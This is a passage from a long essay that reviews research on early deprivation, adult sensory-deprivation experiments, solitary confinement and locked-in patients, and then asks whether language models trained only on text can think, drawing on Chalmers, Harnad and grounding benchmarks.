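After Ceaușescu's government fell in December 1989, British families adopted many children from Romania's orphanages. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children from Romania and 52 children adopted within Britain who had not been deprived. The revolution largely determined when the Romanian children could leave, so the length of a child's stay depended less on the child's own characteristics than it usually does, although it was not randomly assigned.

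*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) divides the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent six to 43 months. The first group included 21 who had come straight from a family home. The researchers chose six months because earlier analyses had found a jump in problems beyond that point. They assessed everyone at ages 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25.

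Children who had left within six months were much like the British adoptees at nearly every age. Among those who stayed longer, far more had an IQ below 80 at six and at 11, but by adulthood such low scores were no more common than among the British adoptees. A study ending at 15 would have missed this recovery.

Other problems lasted into adulthood. Many people in the longer-stay group were still restless and inattentive, or too friendly and intrusive with strangers. Some had what the researchers call quasi-autism, with trouble communicating and obsessive interests. Anxiety and depression became much more common in this group in early adulthood, and 36 per cent were unemployed, compared with 14 per cent of the British adoptees. But 15 people in the longer-stay group, about a fifth, had none of these problems at any assessment.

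The recovery in IQ was probably less complete than it sounds. In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (2020), Mackes, Golm and colleagues tested and scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees who had lived in institutions and 21 of the British adoptees. The Romanian group's average IQ was about 11 points lower. Both findings can be true because a cutoff of 80 counts someone who scores 81 as unimpaired, so a group can rise above it and still be well behind. The scanned group was also only about 40 per cent of the original sample, and the 2017 results estimated adult IQ from just two short subtests.

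The scans showed that the Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6 per cent smaller on average. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about three cubic centimetres. Statistically, brain size accounted for about half of the difference in IQ. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* reports that the white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance fibres, had a smaller volume in many places, but its microscopic organisation seemed unaffected.

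Mackes and colleagues checked several other explanations. Children who stayed longer did not have lower birth weights or more genetic variants associated with a small brain, and the link between length of stay and brain size remained after the researchers adjusted for height. They also found no strong evidence that hunger was responsible, but this check is less convincing because nobody knows exactly what the children had eaten. About 69 per cent of them were seriously underweight when they arrived in Britain. Lighter children also tended to have smaller brains as adults, and the relationship only narrowly missed statistical significance.

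The teenagers in Bucharest still had very low scores despite moving to foster care before they were three, while most of the adoptees in Britain ended up in the normal range. Several differences between the groups may explain this. The adoptees had generally been deprived for less time, 12.5 months on average according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*. Their new families were well off, and only one of the adoptions broke down, whereas more than half of the foster placements ended. The adoptees were also several years older at the last test. If the Bucharest participants improve in their twenties, the late recovery in Britain will seem less unusual.

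### What institutions do elsewhere

Romania's orphanages were unusually bad, but a 2020 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues pooled research on more than 100,000 children from many countries. Growing up in an institution was associated with worse physical growth, cognition and attention, and less strongly with worse emotional and social development. *Child mental health after institutional care in Azerbaijan* notes that the review also found larger delays after longer stays. In the observational studies that followed children after they left, cognition and growth recovered substantially, but social and emotional functioning did not.

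Institutions don't always have this effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies in 19 countries also found lower IQs among children in institutions, but the difference was absent in three of the four least developed countries, according to *Prevalence and Incidence of Traumatic Experiences Among Orphans*. *Three-Year Change in the Wellbeing of Orphaned and Separated Children* followed 1,357 children in institutions and 1,480 in families in five low- and middle-income countries. After three years, the two groups did not differ significantly in cognitive development, and the children in institutions were taller for their age.

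These children were between 6 and 12 when the study began, so many had presumably spent their infancy with a family. Their institutions may also have been better than those in Romania, and the families they were compared with may have been very poor. Institutions vary too much to be treated as a single cause, so the harm must come from something that happens, or fails to happen, in some of them.

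### Anna, Isabelle, the Czech twins and Genie

A few children have endured much more extreme isolation in private homes.

| Child | Age when found | Conditions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (Pennsylvania) | Nearly 6 | Alone in an upstairs room, with little to eat except milk | Learned to walk, and to speak at about the level of a two-year-old; died at 10 |
| Isabelle (Ohio) | About 6½ | A dark room with her deaf mother, who did not speak; too little sunlight and a poor diet | Reached a normal level for her age within about two years |
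| Twin boys (Czechoslovakia) | 7 | From 18 months, a closet and a cellar; beatings and hunger | Average IQ by 14 |
| Genie (California) | 13 years 7 months | From about 20 months, tied to a child's toilet or a crib; almost no speech; beatings and hunger | Learned many words but never mastered grammar |

The sociologist Kingsley Davis compared Anna and Isabelle in the 1940s. Both girls were about six when outsiders found them, and neither could speak. Isabelle's first intelligence test put her at the level of a child under two. She then went very quickly through the usual stages of learning to talk, and by about eight she was doing well at an ordinary school. Anna made much slower progress and never caught up.

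Isabelle had her mother with her, whereas Anna had nobody. Isabelle and her mother communicated by gesture, much as the homesigners in Nicaragua did with their families, so Isabelle had years of practice in making herself understood. She also got expert speech training soon after she was found, and Anna didn't. Anna's mother had scored about 50 on an IQ test, so Anna may have inherited a disability. Any of these differences could explain the result, and we can't tell which one does by comparing only two children.

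A stepmother kept Czech twin boys apart from the rest of the family for more than five years. When they were found, they could barely walk and were frightened of ordinary household objects, and the psychologist Jarmila Koluchová guessed that their IQs were around 40. Two women, who were sisters, later adopted them. By 14 the boys scored about 100, and both later trained for skilled work. But they had each other throughout the isolation, and before it they had spent their first year and a half in a children's home and then with an aunt.

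Genie's father punished her for making noise and let nobody talk to her. After her rescue she learned words quickly and did very well on some visual tests, such as recognising a face in a fragmentary picture. Her sentences remained ungrammatical, as we would expect from research on deaf people who learn a first language late. But her father had believed since her infancy that she was mentally disabled, and the scientists who studied her never agreed on whether he was right. She later lived in a series of foster homes, at least one of them abusive, and stopped speaking for long periods.

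Nobody had tested any of these children before their isolation, so we can't say what they would have been like without it. Parents may be more likely to hide a child who already seems disabled. Cases with extreme outcomes are also more likely to become famous, so the famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens.

Isabelle and the twins are still useful counterexamples. The twins had average IQs at 14, so five years of isolation in early childhood does not make normal intelligence impossible. But each of these children had at least one other person to interact with, and the twins had a fairly ordinary start in life.

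### What was missing

Romania's orphanages provided too little food, hygiene, personal attention and stimulation, all at the same time. Genie and the twins also lived in fear. The psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan have proposed separating deprivation from threat, two kinds of bad experience that researchers often add together. *Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning* defines deprivation as "the absence of expected cognitive and social learning experiences". Threat means harm or the danger of it, as when a parent hits a child or the child sees violence at home.

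According to *Childhood adversities and memory function in later life*, the theory predicts that deprivation will mostly affect language, executive function and other complex thinking, while threat will change how a person detects danger and controls emotions. A child who is beaten but whose parents talk to her a great deal should therefore have more trouble with fear than with reasoning, and a child who is safe but ignored should have more trouble with reasoning than with fear.

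*Testing Deprivation and Threat* (Carozza, Holmes and Astle, 2022) tested this theory with a preregistered analysis of data from a large British study of families. Deprivation and threat formed separate groups in the data, as expected. But early deprivation was associated with both later cognition and later emotional functioning, so the effects were less neatly divided than predicted. More kinds of deprivation in infancy than in middle childhood were linked to these outcomes. These associations don't prove causation, because parents who neglect a child also pass on genes that may affect the same outcomes.

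Even if the theory is right, "deprivation" is too broad a term for the question about sensory data. *Mediating mechanisms of the relationship between exposure to deprivation and threat* defines it as an environment that isn't complex enough for the child's stage of development, mainly because it lacks cognitive and social stimulation. That could mean a bare ceiling or parents who never speak. Like many studies, it measures deprivation by the family's income and education, because good information about life at home is rare. *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control* warns that poverty may make deprivation more likely but is not the same thing.

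Institutions that deprived children of only some things are more useful evidence. In the first half of the 20th century, staff in Swiss infant homes were so afraid of germs that they touched the babies as little as possible. *Development and Health of Adults Formerly Placed in Infant Care Institutions* describes strict hygiene and feeding to a rigid schedule. When the paediatrician Marie Meierhofer examined such infants around 1960, many were behind in their development, although they were clean and had enough to eat. So hunger is probably not the whole explanation in Romania.

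In the 2000s a Russian and American team worked with three orphanages in St Petersburg that already had adequate food, medical care and toys. In one, they trained the staff to respond warmly to the children and reorganised the home so that each child saw the same few adults every day. In the second they only trained the staff, and in the third they changed nothing. The children in the first home improved most, in physical growth as well as mental development, although their diet had not changed. Because there was only one home for each condition, something else about the first home could have helped, but a shortage of toys or things to look at doesn't easily explain the result.

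An older study by the psychologist Wayne Dennis supports the other side. He followed children from the Crèche, a foundling home in Beirut where a few overworked women looked after the babies. At about six, the girls moved to one institution and the boys to another. The girls' institution offered very little to do, while the boys had more varied activities, outings and contact with educated adults. As teenagers, the girls had average IQs of roughly 50 and the boys about 80. Neither group had parents, so Dennis thought the difference came from cognitive stimulation rather than the lack of a mother. Other differences between the institutions, or between the boys and girls themselves, could also have contributed. Children adopted before the age of two generally reached normal scores.

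The Bucharest trial provides some evidence about how foster care affected IQ. Trained observers had rated how well each child's caregiver looked after them in early childhood. Differences in this rating statistically accounted for 49 per cent of foster care's effect on IQ at 18. How securely the child was attached to the caregiver accounted for 71 per cent. These figures overlap, so they can't be added. Height, weight, head size and motor development did not explain the effect.

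These percentages should be read with caution because researchers randomly assigned children to foster care, but not to warmer or colder families. Bright, responsive toddlers may get better care from foster parents, in which case the child's intelligence would explain the good care. The caregiving score also combined affection with activities that stimulate thinking. Humphreys and colleagues suspect that affection mattered more, but acknowledge that better food, schools or neighbourhoods could have contributed.

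### Does this count as evidence about sensory richness?

A defender of Caledonian2 can reasonably argue that it does. A baby who lies in a cot all day sees the same bars and ceiling, has nothing to handle and can't go anywhere. His surroundings lack variety and hardly respond to what he does, so they lack two of the four properties of rich experience. The longer the adoptees had lived like this, the smaller their brains were. The children's scores rose when families gave them a richer life, and the random draw in Bucharest makes it hard to attribute that rise to their genes. Dennis's boys even seem to have benefited from variety though they didn't get parents.

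People born blind have about average verbal IQ scores if they have no other disability. The orphanage children could see, so they took in far more raw data than a blind child does, but they still did much worse. If the amount of sensory data were what mattered, the orphanage children should have done better than the blind children.

The trial's detailed results support the same conclusion. At 18, the foster-care group's largest advantage was in verbal comprehension, at about 11 points. In perceptual reasoning, which involves patterns and pictures, the difference was about six points and could have been due to chance. A shortage of conversation would produce roughly this pattern, while a shortage of things to look at should presumably have harmed visual reasoning at least as much as vocabulary. But both differences were measured too imprecisely to be sure that one is really larger than the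 other.

A caregiver also provides sensory input, however. Her face moves, her voice changes, and she carries the baby from room to room. Perhaps the orphanage children needed this varied and responsive input, and could in principle have got it from a machine. None of the studies can rule that out, because nobody has given infants plenty of stimulation without care, or devoted care in monotonous surroundings, and it would be unethical to do so.

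There is good evidence that early deprivation of some kind lowers intelligence, and fairly good evidence that unresponsive care is a large part of it. The second finding fits the progress of the deafblind pupils, and it supports a version of the developmental claim in which a child needs input that responds to what they do. Caledonian2's version was about a mind that could not form at all. The participants with the lowest scores in Bucharest don't fit that version, because they could talk, form relationships and learn, although their average score of 65 is a severe disadvantage in life.

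## Adults cut off from stimulation

The maintenance claim is about minds that have already formed, so researchers can test it on adult volunteers. Caledonian2 predicted that an uploaded Einstein, shown one frame a decade, would go mad and die. Some psychiatrists of the 1950s might have agreed that he would go mad. *Sensory Deprivation*, a review of the early evidence, concludes that mental stability depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. It lists hallucinations, delusions and confusion among the effects in extreme cases.

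### The McGill cubicle

In 1951 Donald Hebb's group at McGill University began paying male students to do nothing in a series of experiments. The researchers wanted to understand brainwashing, a new word from the Korean War, and the lapses of attention in people who watch a radar screen for hours. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reports that the psychologist Woodburn Heron, who also worked on the restricted dogs, paid $20 a day.

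Each student lay on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. Translucent goggles let him see only a foggy glow, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled his sense of touch, and a steady hum covered other sounds. He got up only to eat or use the toilet. William Bexton, Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results, from 22 students, in 1954. Most had stayed for two or three days.

*Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972) reviews the McGill findings and attempts to repeat them. The McGill students did badly on anagrams, number problems and tests of verbal fluency, but could still repeat strings of digits and learn associations. They complained that they couldn't concentrate, and they became restless and irritable. When the experimenters offered them dull recordings, such as stock-market reports and sermons for children, they asked for more of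 them in the second half of their stay than in the first.

Most of them also hallucinated. About two thirds saw lights or geometric shapes, and the rest saw more complex images, such as people and landscapes. One student watched a procession of squirrels with sacks over their shoulders. When students came out after six days in the cubicle, the walls seemed to bend and the experimenter seemed to grow and shrink. Some of these distortions lasted a whole day.

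Other laboratories could not reproduce the distortions, even after 14 days of deprivation. Zubek suspected that some unusual combination of procedure, personality and motivation had caused them at McGill, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

The hallucinations recurred in other studies, but how often depended on what researchers counted. In 1967 Sidney Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in darkness and silence for three days. When asked whether they had seen lights, spots, patterns or objects, 74 per cent said yes. Only 23 per cent had seen something they couldn't control, and only 2 per cent had seen something that also seemed real, at least at first.

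### A week in Manitoba

John Zubek, who had earlier tested the "bright" and "dull" rats, ran longer experiments at the University of Manitoba from 1959, some of them lasting two weeks. He compared two kinds of deprivation. In one, volunteers lay in darkness and silence. In the other, they had light and noise at ordinary levels but without any pattern, as at McGill. He gave both groups the same mental tests after seven days:

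| Condition | Abilities that fell | Abilities that held |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatterned light and noise | Arithmetic, numerical and abstract reasoning, verbal fluency, spatial visualisation, recognising figures | Repeating digits, rote verbal learning |
| Darkness and silence | Remembering and recognising nonsense syllables | Everything else in the same set of tests |

The volunteers who received more light and sound did worse, and their brain rhythms slowed more. Zubek and Welch (1963), in *Electroencephalographic Changes after Prolonged Sensory and Perceptual Deprivation*, measured electrical rhythms at the back of the brain, which normally run at about ten cycles a second. A week of unpatterned light and noise slowed them by 1.21 cycles a second, and a week of darkness and silence by 0.85. A lack of sensory input can't explain this difference, because the rhythms slowed more in the group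 that received more input.

Some abilities improved. People who spent a week in darkness, but could otherwise hear and feel normally, became more sensitive to touch, pain, sounds and smells. Memory for meaningful material also improved during the first 24 hours of deprivation, then declined. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld noticed that people coped well with familiar tasks that had one right answer but badly with open-ended ones. After a day in darkness and silence, for instance, they made up stories that were at least a third shorter. This suggests that the uploaded Einstein would struggle to devise a theory, which is a very open-ended task.

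About a third of North American volunteers quit early, whether the plan was for two days or fourteen. Scores at the end of a long experiment therefore come from the people who could stand it, and may understate the harm to everyone else. Even those who finished fourteen days had trouble motivating themselves for an average of three and a half days afterwards, and for up to eight.

When Zubek had volunteers do physical exercises during a week of unpatterned light and noise, nearly all the impairments in thinking and coordination disappeared, though just as many people quit as without them. The exercises gave the volunteers something to do and sensations that changed when they moved, but no information about the outside world.

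### The room with the emergency button

A volunteer who signs a legal release and then sees a panic button will expect something unpleasant. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested whether that expectation could produce symptoms without sensory deprivation. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours. The room had two comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and about 2,000 sheets of numbers that the student could add up if he wanted. He could walk around and hear birds, cars and voices.

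For ten of the students, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about fainting spells and left a tray of drugs marked "Emergency Tray" in view. These students signed a release form, and their room had a red button labelled "Emergency Alarm". The experimenter told the other ten that they were a control group and could knock on the window if they wanted to leave.

The first group did worse on 13 of 14 measures, taken from tests that earlier researchers had used to detect sensory deprivation. Six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10% level, where chance alone would produce about one or two such results in 14. Students in this group saw the walls waver and the numbers blur into inkblots, and one pressed the button. Orne and Scheibe thought they looked almost as if they were being tortured, while most of the controls sat quietly or did sums. But the experimenter knew which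 group each student was in, and this could have influenced his impressions.

Orne and Scheibe cautioned that their data showed nothing about the effects of real deprivation. Expectation can't easily explain all of those effects. Neither the first McGill students nor the researchers expected hallucinations. It also isn't obvious why expectation would impair people more in unpatterned light than in darkness, since both conditions were similarly strange. The Human Resources Research Office's *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), a report for the US Army, found that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle changed many aspects of behaviour, but that the effects depended on many conditions besides the isolation.

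Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people a panic button and put them in a deprivation chamber for 15 minutes. Afterwards, the participants reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood. Those who were already prone to hallucinations had the most perceptual distortions.

### Floating

In the 1950s the neuroscientist John Lilly suspended volunteers in warm water with masks over their faces. Zubek describes this as the most severe method, which people could bear for at most about eight hours. In modern flotation, a person lies face up in very salty water in a dark, quiet tank, usually for an hour, and can get out at any time. Suedfeld and others renamed the technique "restricted environmental stimulation". People came to regard it as beneficial, which led Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill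 (1991) to revisit Orne and Scheibe's experiment in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*.

Recent trials of floating are mostly reassuring. In 2018 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders float for an hour, and they felt much less anxious afterwards. The study had no untreated group of patients, so some of the relief may have come from lying down for an hour or from hoping that the treatment would work. In 2024 McKenna Garland and colleagues randomly assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions of floating or of resting in a reclining chair. Most participants completed the sessions, with no serious harm. A 2021 trial of 99 people with chronic pain found that floating had no lasting advantage over a sham version.

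An hour in a tank shows that a large drop in sensory input isn't unpleasant in itself, since the tank's darkness and silence can relax someone who chose them and knows when they will end. But an hour is too short to show what a decade would do.

### Confinement, company and control

Most deprivation experiments also confined people to a small space and isolated them from others. To separate these effects, Zubek and his colleagues confined some volunteers for a week in a chamber with pictures, books, radio, television and visitors. Others stayed in the same chamber without visitors and had a slide viewer and recorded music instead of television and radio. The researchers compared both groups with people who lived normally and with people deprived of patterned light and sound.

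Confinement caused about half of the slowing in the brain's rhythms and sensory restriction caused the rest, with no added effect from social isolation. The impairments in thinking came almost entirely from sensory restriction. But confined people with visitors and television still reported restlessness, muddled thinking and experiences resembling hallucinations, though less often than the other participants. Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues (1968), in *Responses to confinement*, found that even eight hours of confinement was stressful for people who had company and ordinary stimulation. Without a control group that is confined but not deprived, a researcher may attribute the effects of confinement to the lack of light and sound. Harper and Zubek (1976), in *Changes in critical flicker frequency during prolonged visual deprivation*, included such a group and found that a week of visual deprivation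 made no difference to how people perceived a flickering light.

Solitary confinement can last much longer than a week, and unlike these volunteers, prisoners can't leave. Many spend 22 or 23 hours a day in a cell for months or years. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 such prisoners in Massachusetts, many of whom had panic attacks, distorted perceptions, trouble thinking and violent fantasies. Ten years later the psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California, and about four in ten reported hallucinations. Grassian's prisoners were suing over their conditions, and neither researcher had tested the men before they went into isolation.

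Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Some were in solitary confinement and others in ordinary prison units, and each group included men with and without mental illness. The isolated men had more symptoms than ordinary prisoners from the start. The researchers expected them to deteriorate, but most stayed the same or improved slightly, much as the comparison groups did.

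Grassian, Haney and others criticized the study. Many of the isolated men had already been in punishment cells before their first test, so the worst decline could have happened by then. Some men in the comparison groups also spent time in isolation, which would hide a difference. The results relied heavily on questionnaires, which prisoners may answer guardedly if they think staff could see the answers. These flaws are serious, but they aren't evidence that the men declined. The study still makes it less likely that most isolated prisoners steadily deteriorate over a year, though it provides little evidence about those who react badly.

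Some adults clearly do react badly. In 2014 Fatos Kaba and colleagues reported that about 7 per cent of admissions to New York City's jails had involved solitary confinement, but these accounted for 53 per cent of acts of self-harm. Jails may isolate people who were already disturbed, and some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of isolation. Still, it may be roughly true that a minority "go mad and die".

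Albert Woodfox spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana, most of it in a cell about two metres by three. He had attacks of claustrophobia, but he studied law, taught another prisoner to read and published a memoir after his release in 2016. He had books and could shout to the men in nearby cells, so his stimulation was limited but far from absent.

Solitary confinement is therefore weak evidence about the effects of losing sensory input. Many isolation units are noisy and keep a light on all night. Their prisoners chiefly lack company, movement, variety and any say in when their isolation will end. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini spent about 500 days alone in a cave, until April 2023. She had books, knew she could leave, and came out in good spirits. One volunteer proves little about the average person, but her stay suggests that choice matters a great deal.

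### Seeing without input

One explanation of the hallucinations is that the brain never passively receives a picture. On this view it constantly predicts what its senses will report, and uses the actual signals to correct the prediction. Suppose it expects a patch of a scene to have brightness *m*, while the eye reports *s*. If *p* measures how much it trusts the expectation and *q* how much it trusts the eye, the best combined estimate is

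(*p* × *m* + *q* × *s*) / (*p* + *q*).

With an expected brightness of 8, a reported brightness of 2, *p* = 1 and *q* = 9, the estimate is 2.6, close to the reported brightness. If fog makes the eye's signal nearly useless and *q* falls to 0.1, the estimate rises to about 7.5, so the person sees mostly what the brain expected.

This explains why expectations take over, but not why anyone would expect to see squirrels. David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey (2013) give a fuller account in their model of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who lose their sight see patterns, faces or small figures and usually know these aren't real. The researchers trained an artificial network on images and then cut off its input. The network's cells adjusted their sensitivity to maintain their usual level of activity, so without input they became more excitable, and the network began to produce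 the kinds of images it had learned. In a thesis from the McGill experiments, Doane (1955) had already compared deprivation with the phantom limbs that people feel after an amputation.

People can hallucinate when deprived of only one sense. Mind Hacks cites a 2004 study in which healthy people began to hallucinate while blindfolded for 96 hours. But a lack of input can't fully explain this, because people hallucinate less in complete darkness than in unpatterned light. Perhaps the brain misinterprets faint irregularities in the light.

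This account supports Caledonian2 better than the idea of a mind eating its memories does. If a brain kept learning from its own uncorrected predictions, its errors could reinforce one another for years. Nobody knows whether this would happen, because no experiment has come close to lasting long enough.

### Locked in

A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone fully conscious but unable to move anything except their eyes. People with this condition, called locked-in syndrome, still see, hear and often feel touch. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir by blinking to choose letters. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues adapted mental tests for ten locked-in patients, and those whose damage was confined to the brainstem did about as well as healthy people. In a French survey published in 2011, 47 of 65 patients described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy, though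 the unhappiest may not have replied.

These patients have lost nearly all control over their bodies, yet their minds keep working. Unlike the McGill students, they have changing surroundings to watch and usually someone who responds when they blink.

Some people with motor neurone disease eventually lose even their eye movements. The neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer suggested that purposeful thought might then die out, because nothing the person wanted would have any effect. In 2022 he and his colleagues described a completely locked-in man who learned to choose letters by changing the activity of cells near electrodes in his brain. The man asked for particular foods and sent messages to his small son. A journal had retracted an earlier paper by members of the same team, so independent confirmation would be welcome. If the report is right, he remained capable of purposeful thought for at least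 some months after losing every ordinary way of acting, although he could still hear.

### Ten years between frames

The longest Manitoba experiments lasted 14 days, so they could have missed effects that start later. When Soviet researchers kept three men in social isolation for 60 days, the men's breathing rate and blood pressure began to fall only after about the twentieth day. Ten years is about 260 times as long as the longest Manitoba experiments. If a human upload spent that time awake in featureless fog, with no company and no way out, madness seems very likely. It is stranger to predict that the upload would die, because it has no body to neglect or injure.

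But an uploaded mind would not have to live through the decade. Whoever runs the computer could slow it down, or pause it after each frame and restart it when the next one arrives, so Einstein would see the frames one after another with no gap. Something similar happens in *That Alien Message*, where most of humanity is in cryonic suspension and nine people run the Earth by the time the aliens explain how to reply.

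A paused mind can't think, and Yudkowsky's humans get their advantage from long stretches of thought between frames. The operator could instead let Einstein work for as long as he was making progress, with books, colleagues and a simulated garden to walk in. None of these would give him information about the aliens, but they would supply the variety and response that the students in the cubicle lacked. Caledonian2 was probably right that a human mind needs such stimulation to keep going, though it doesn't have to come from the signal the mind is trying to understand.

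## Machines that learned from text alone

A language model trained only on text has never seen, heard or touched anything, unlike a volunteer in a dark room, who has years of earlier experience. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of writing. Many of the best-known models before 2023 had no other training data, yet they could answer questions, translate and write simple programs. They look like a counterexample to Caledonian2's developmental claim.

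A critic of this argument could deny that anything without senses can think, however well it does on tests. Or the critic could accept the machines' ability but point out that people with senses wrote their training text.

### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument that language models can't think, and then attacks it:

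1. A language model has no senses.
2. Nothing can really think unless it has senses.
3. So a language model can't really think.

He mainly targets the second premise, which he states more carefully as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense then or earlier. This allows for a person who keeps thinking after losing every sense. He also defines sensing broadly, so that any input from outside, any sensory experience or any picture-like mental image counts. Both choices make the premise easier to defend, so a counterexample has to be extreme.

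Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna had a similar idea. He imagined a man created fully grown and floating in still air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart, and thought the man would still know that he existed. But the floating man isn't a pure thinker, because he could see and feel if someone let him. Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

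We can conceive of such a system without obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that anything we can conceive of this way is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. He considers five theories that might provide one, which tie thought to sensory representations, the environment, tools, the body or movement. On the weak version of each theory, some thoughts depend on the factor it names, and on the strong version, all thoughts do. He finds the weak versions plausible, but only a strong one would rule out a pure thinker. For example, the concept of red may well depend on seeing red, but it is much harder to believe that the concept of two depends on seeing anything.

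A pure thinker, which has no senses, would have a limited mental life. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could even speculate that the world contains quantities related by laws. It could not fully grasp what "red" or "walking" means, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would supply that connection, because people's use of Obama's name traces back to the man himself. A system that reads their words can therefore think about him too, if it can think at all. Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think.

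Philosophers dispute whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. But even if Chalmers is right that a mind without senses could exist, the developmental claim is about how a mind forms. An engineer might build arithmetic into such a mind from the start, so it would never have to learn anything. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born without any senses, including those inside the body, would very likely never come to think.

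### Words without things

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. He concluded that some symbols must get their meaning directly from the senses, and he called the question of how they do so the symbol grounding problem. *Language writ large*, a discussion of ChatGPT, takes the same view. It holds that language models completely lack the sensory and motor links that let people connect words to things, and suggests that regularities in language itself produce some of the apparent depth of their output.

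On the other side, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, and that a system can learn these relations from text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* takes a middle position. It compares a word to an index number in a shared codebook. Text contains the numbers and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine. The content of each entry, however, is in the reader, who acquired it through the senses.

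This dispute is about meaning, but a system might solve problems across many kinds of tasks, and so be generally intelligent, even if its words meant nothing to it. The dispute matters here only if a lack of meaning causes failures. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted such failures in 2020, saying in a passage Chalmers quotes that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence.

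Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent agent needs grounding but not a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well without it, but the other three do. An agent can't prefer one situation to another unless something outside its symbols makes one better, and it can't learn what causes what unless it acts and sees the result.

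But a digital world can supply all of this. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing, tracks which methods pay best, and asks a cooperative human to make bank transfers. Its bank balance would ground its symbols, because the balance depends on what the agent does, not on what it writes about the balance.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, as they admit. A definition that leaves out motivation makes grounding less necessary. They also assert, without testing it, that a program without interaction couldn't generalise beyond its training. A bank balance provides very little data. If it counts as grounding, then they require only input that responds to the learner, which is one of the four properties of rich experience and need not come through anything like an eye or a hand.

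### Rating a flower without smelling one

Early tests gave mixed results. Chalmers describes studies in which models trained only on text about colours or directions arranged these concepts internally in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that if grounded and ungrounded models don't differ measurably, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

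More recent work has found differences. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 English words. Thousands of people had already rated such words in earlier studies, judging, for instance, how pleasant a flower is and how much they experience it by smelling or through actions of the hand. The researchers gave four models the same instructions, but changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" because the models kept replying that they had no body.

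People disagree about such things, so the fair benchmark for a model is how closely one person's ratings match another's. The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did.

| Model | Training data | General scales, such as pleasantness (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
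| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained without images did not match people on any scale for the senses or movement. To explain the gap on movement, Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, or that people seldom describe movements in writing. For example, people rarely need to write down which muscles they use to pick a flower.

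GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were largest on the scales most related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. But GPT-4 was also a newer and generally stronger model, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to separate these causes. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it did no better than the text models on the sensory scales. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. So images probably aren't the only way to improve on these scales.

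These ratings measure how human a model's concepts are, so a model that fails to match them doesn't necessarily lack intelligence. A person born blind might also give unusual answers about how much people experience a cloud by sight, but we wouldn't conclude that she reasons badly.

### Do pictures help?

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a test of 1,400 questions with right and wrong answers. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions are all in words, so a model without vision can take the test.

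The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 per cent right, against 86 per cent for people. To find out whether pictures help, the researchers compared text models with versions that other developers had built from them by adding image training:

| Text model | Accuracy | Version with images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
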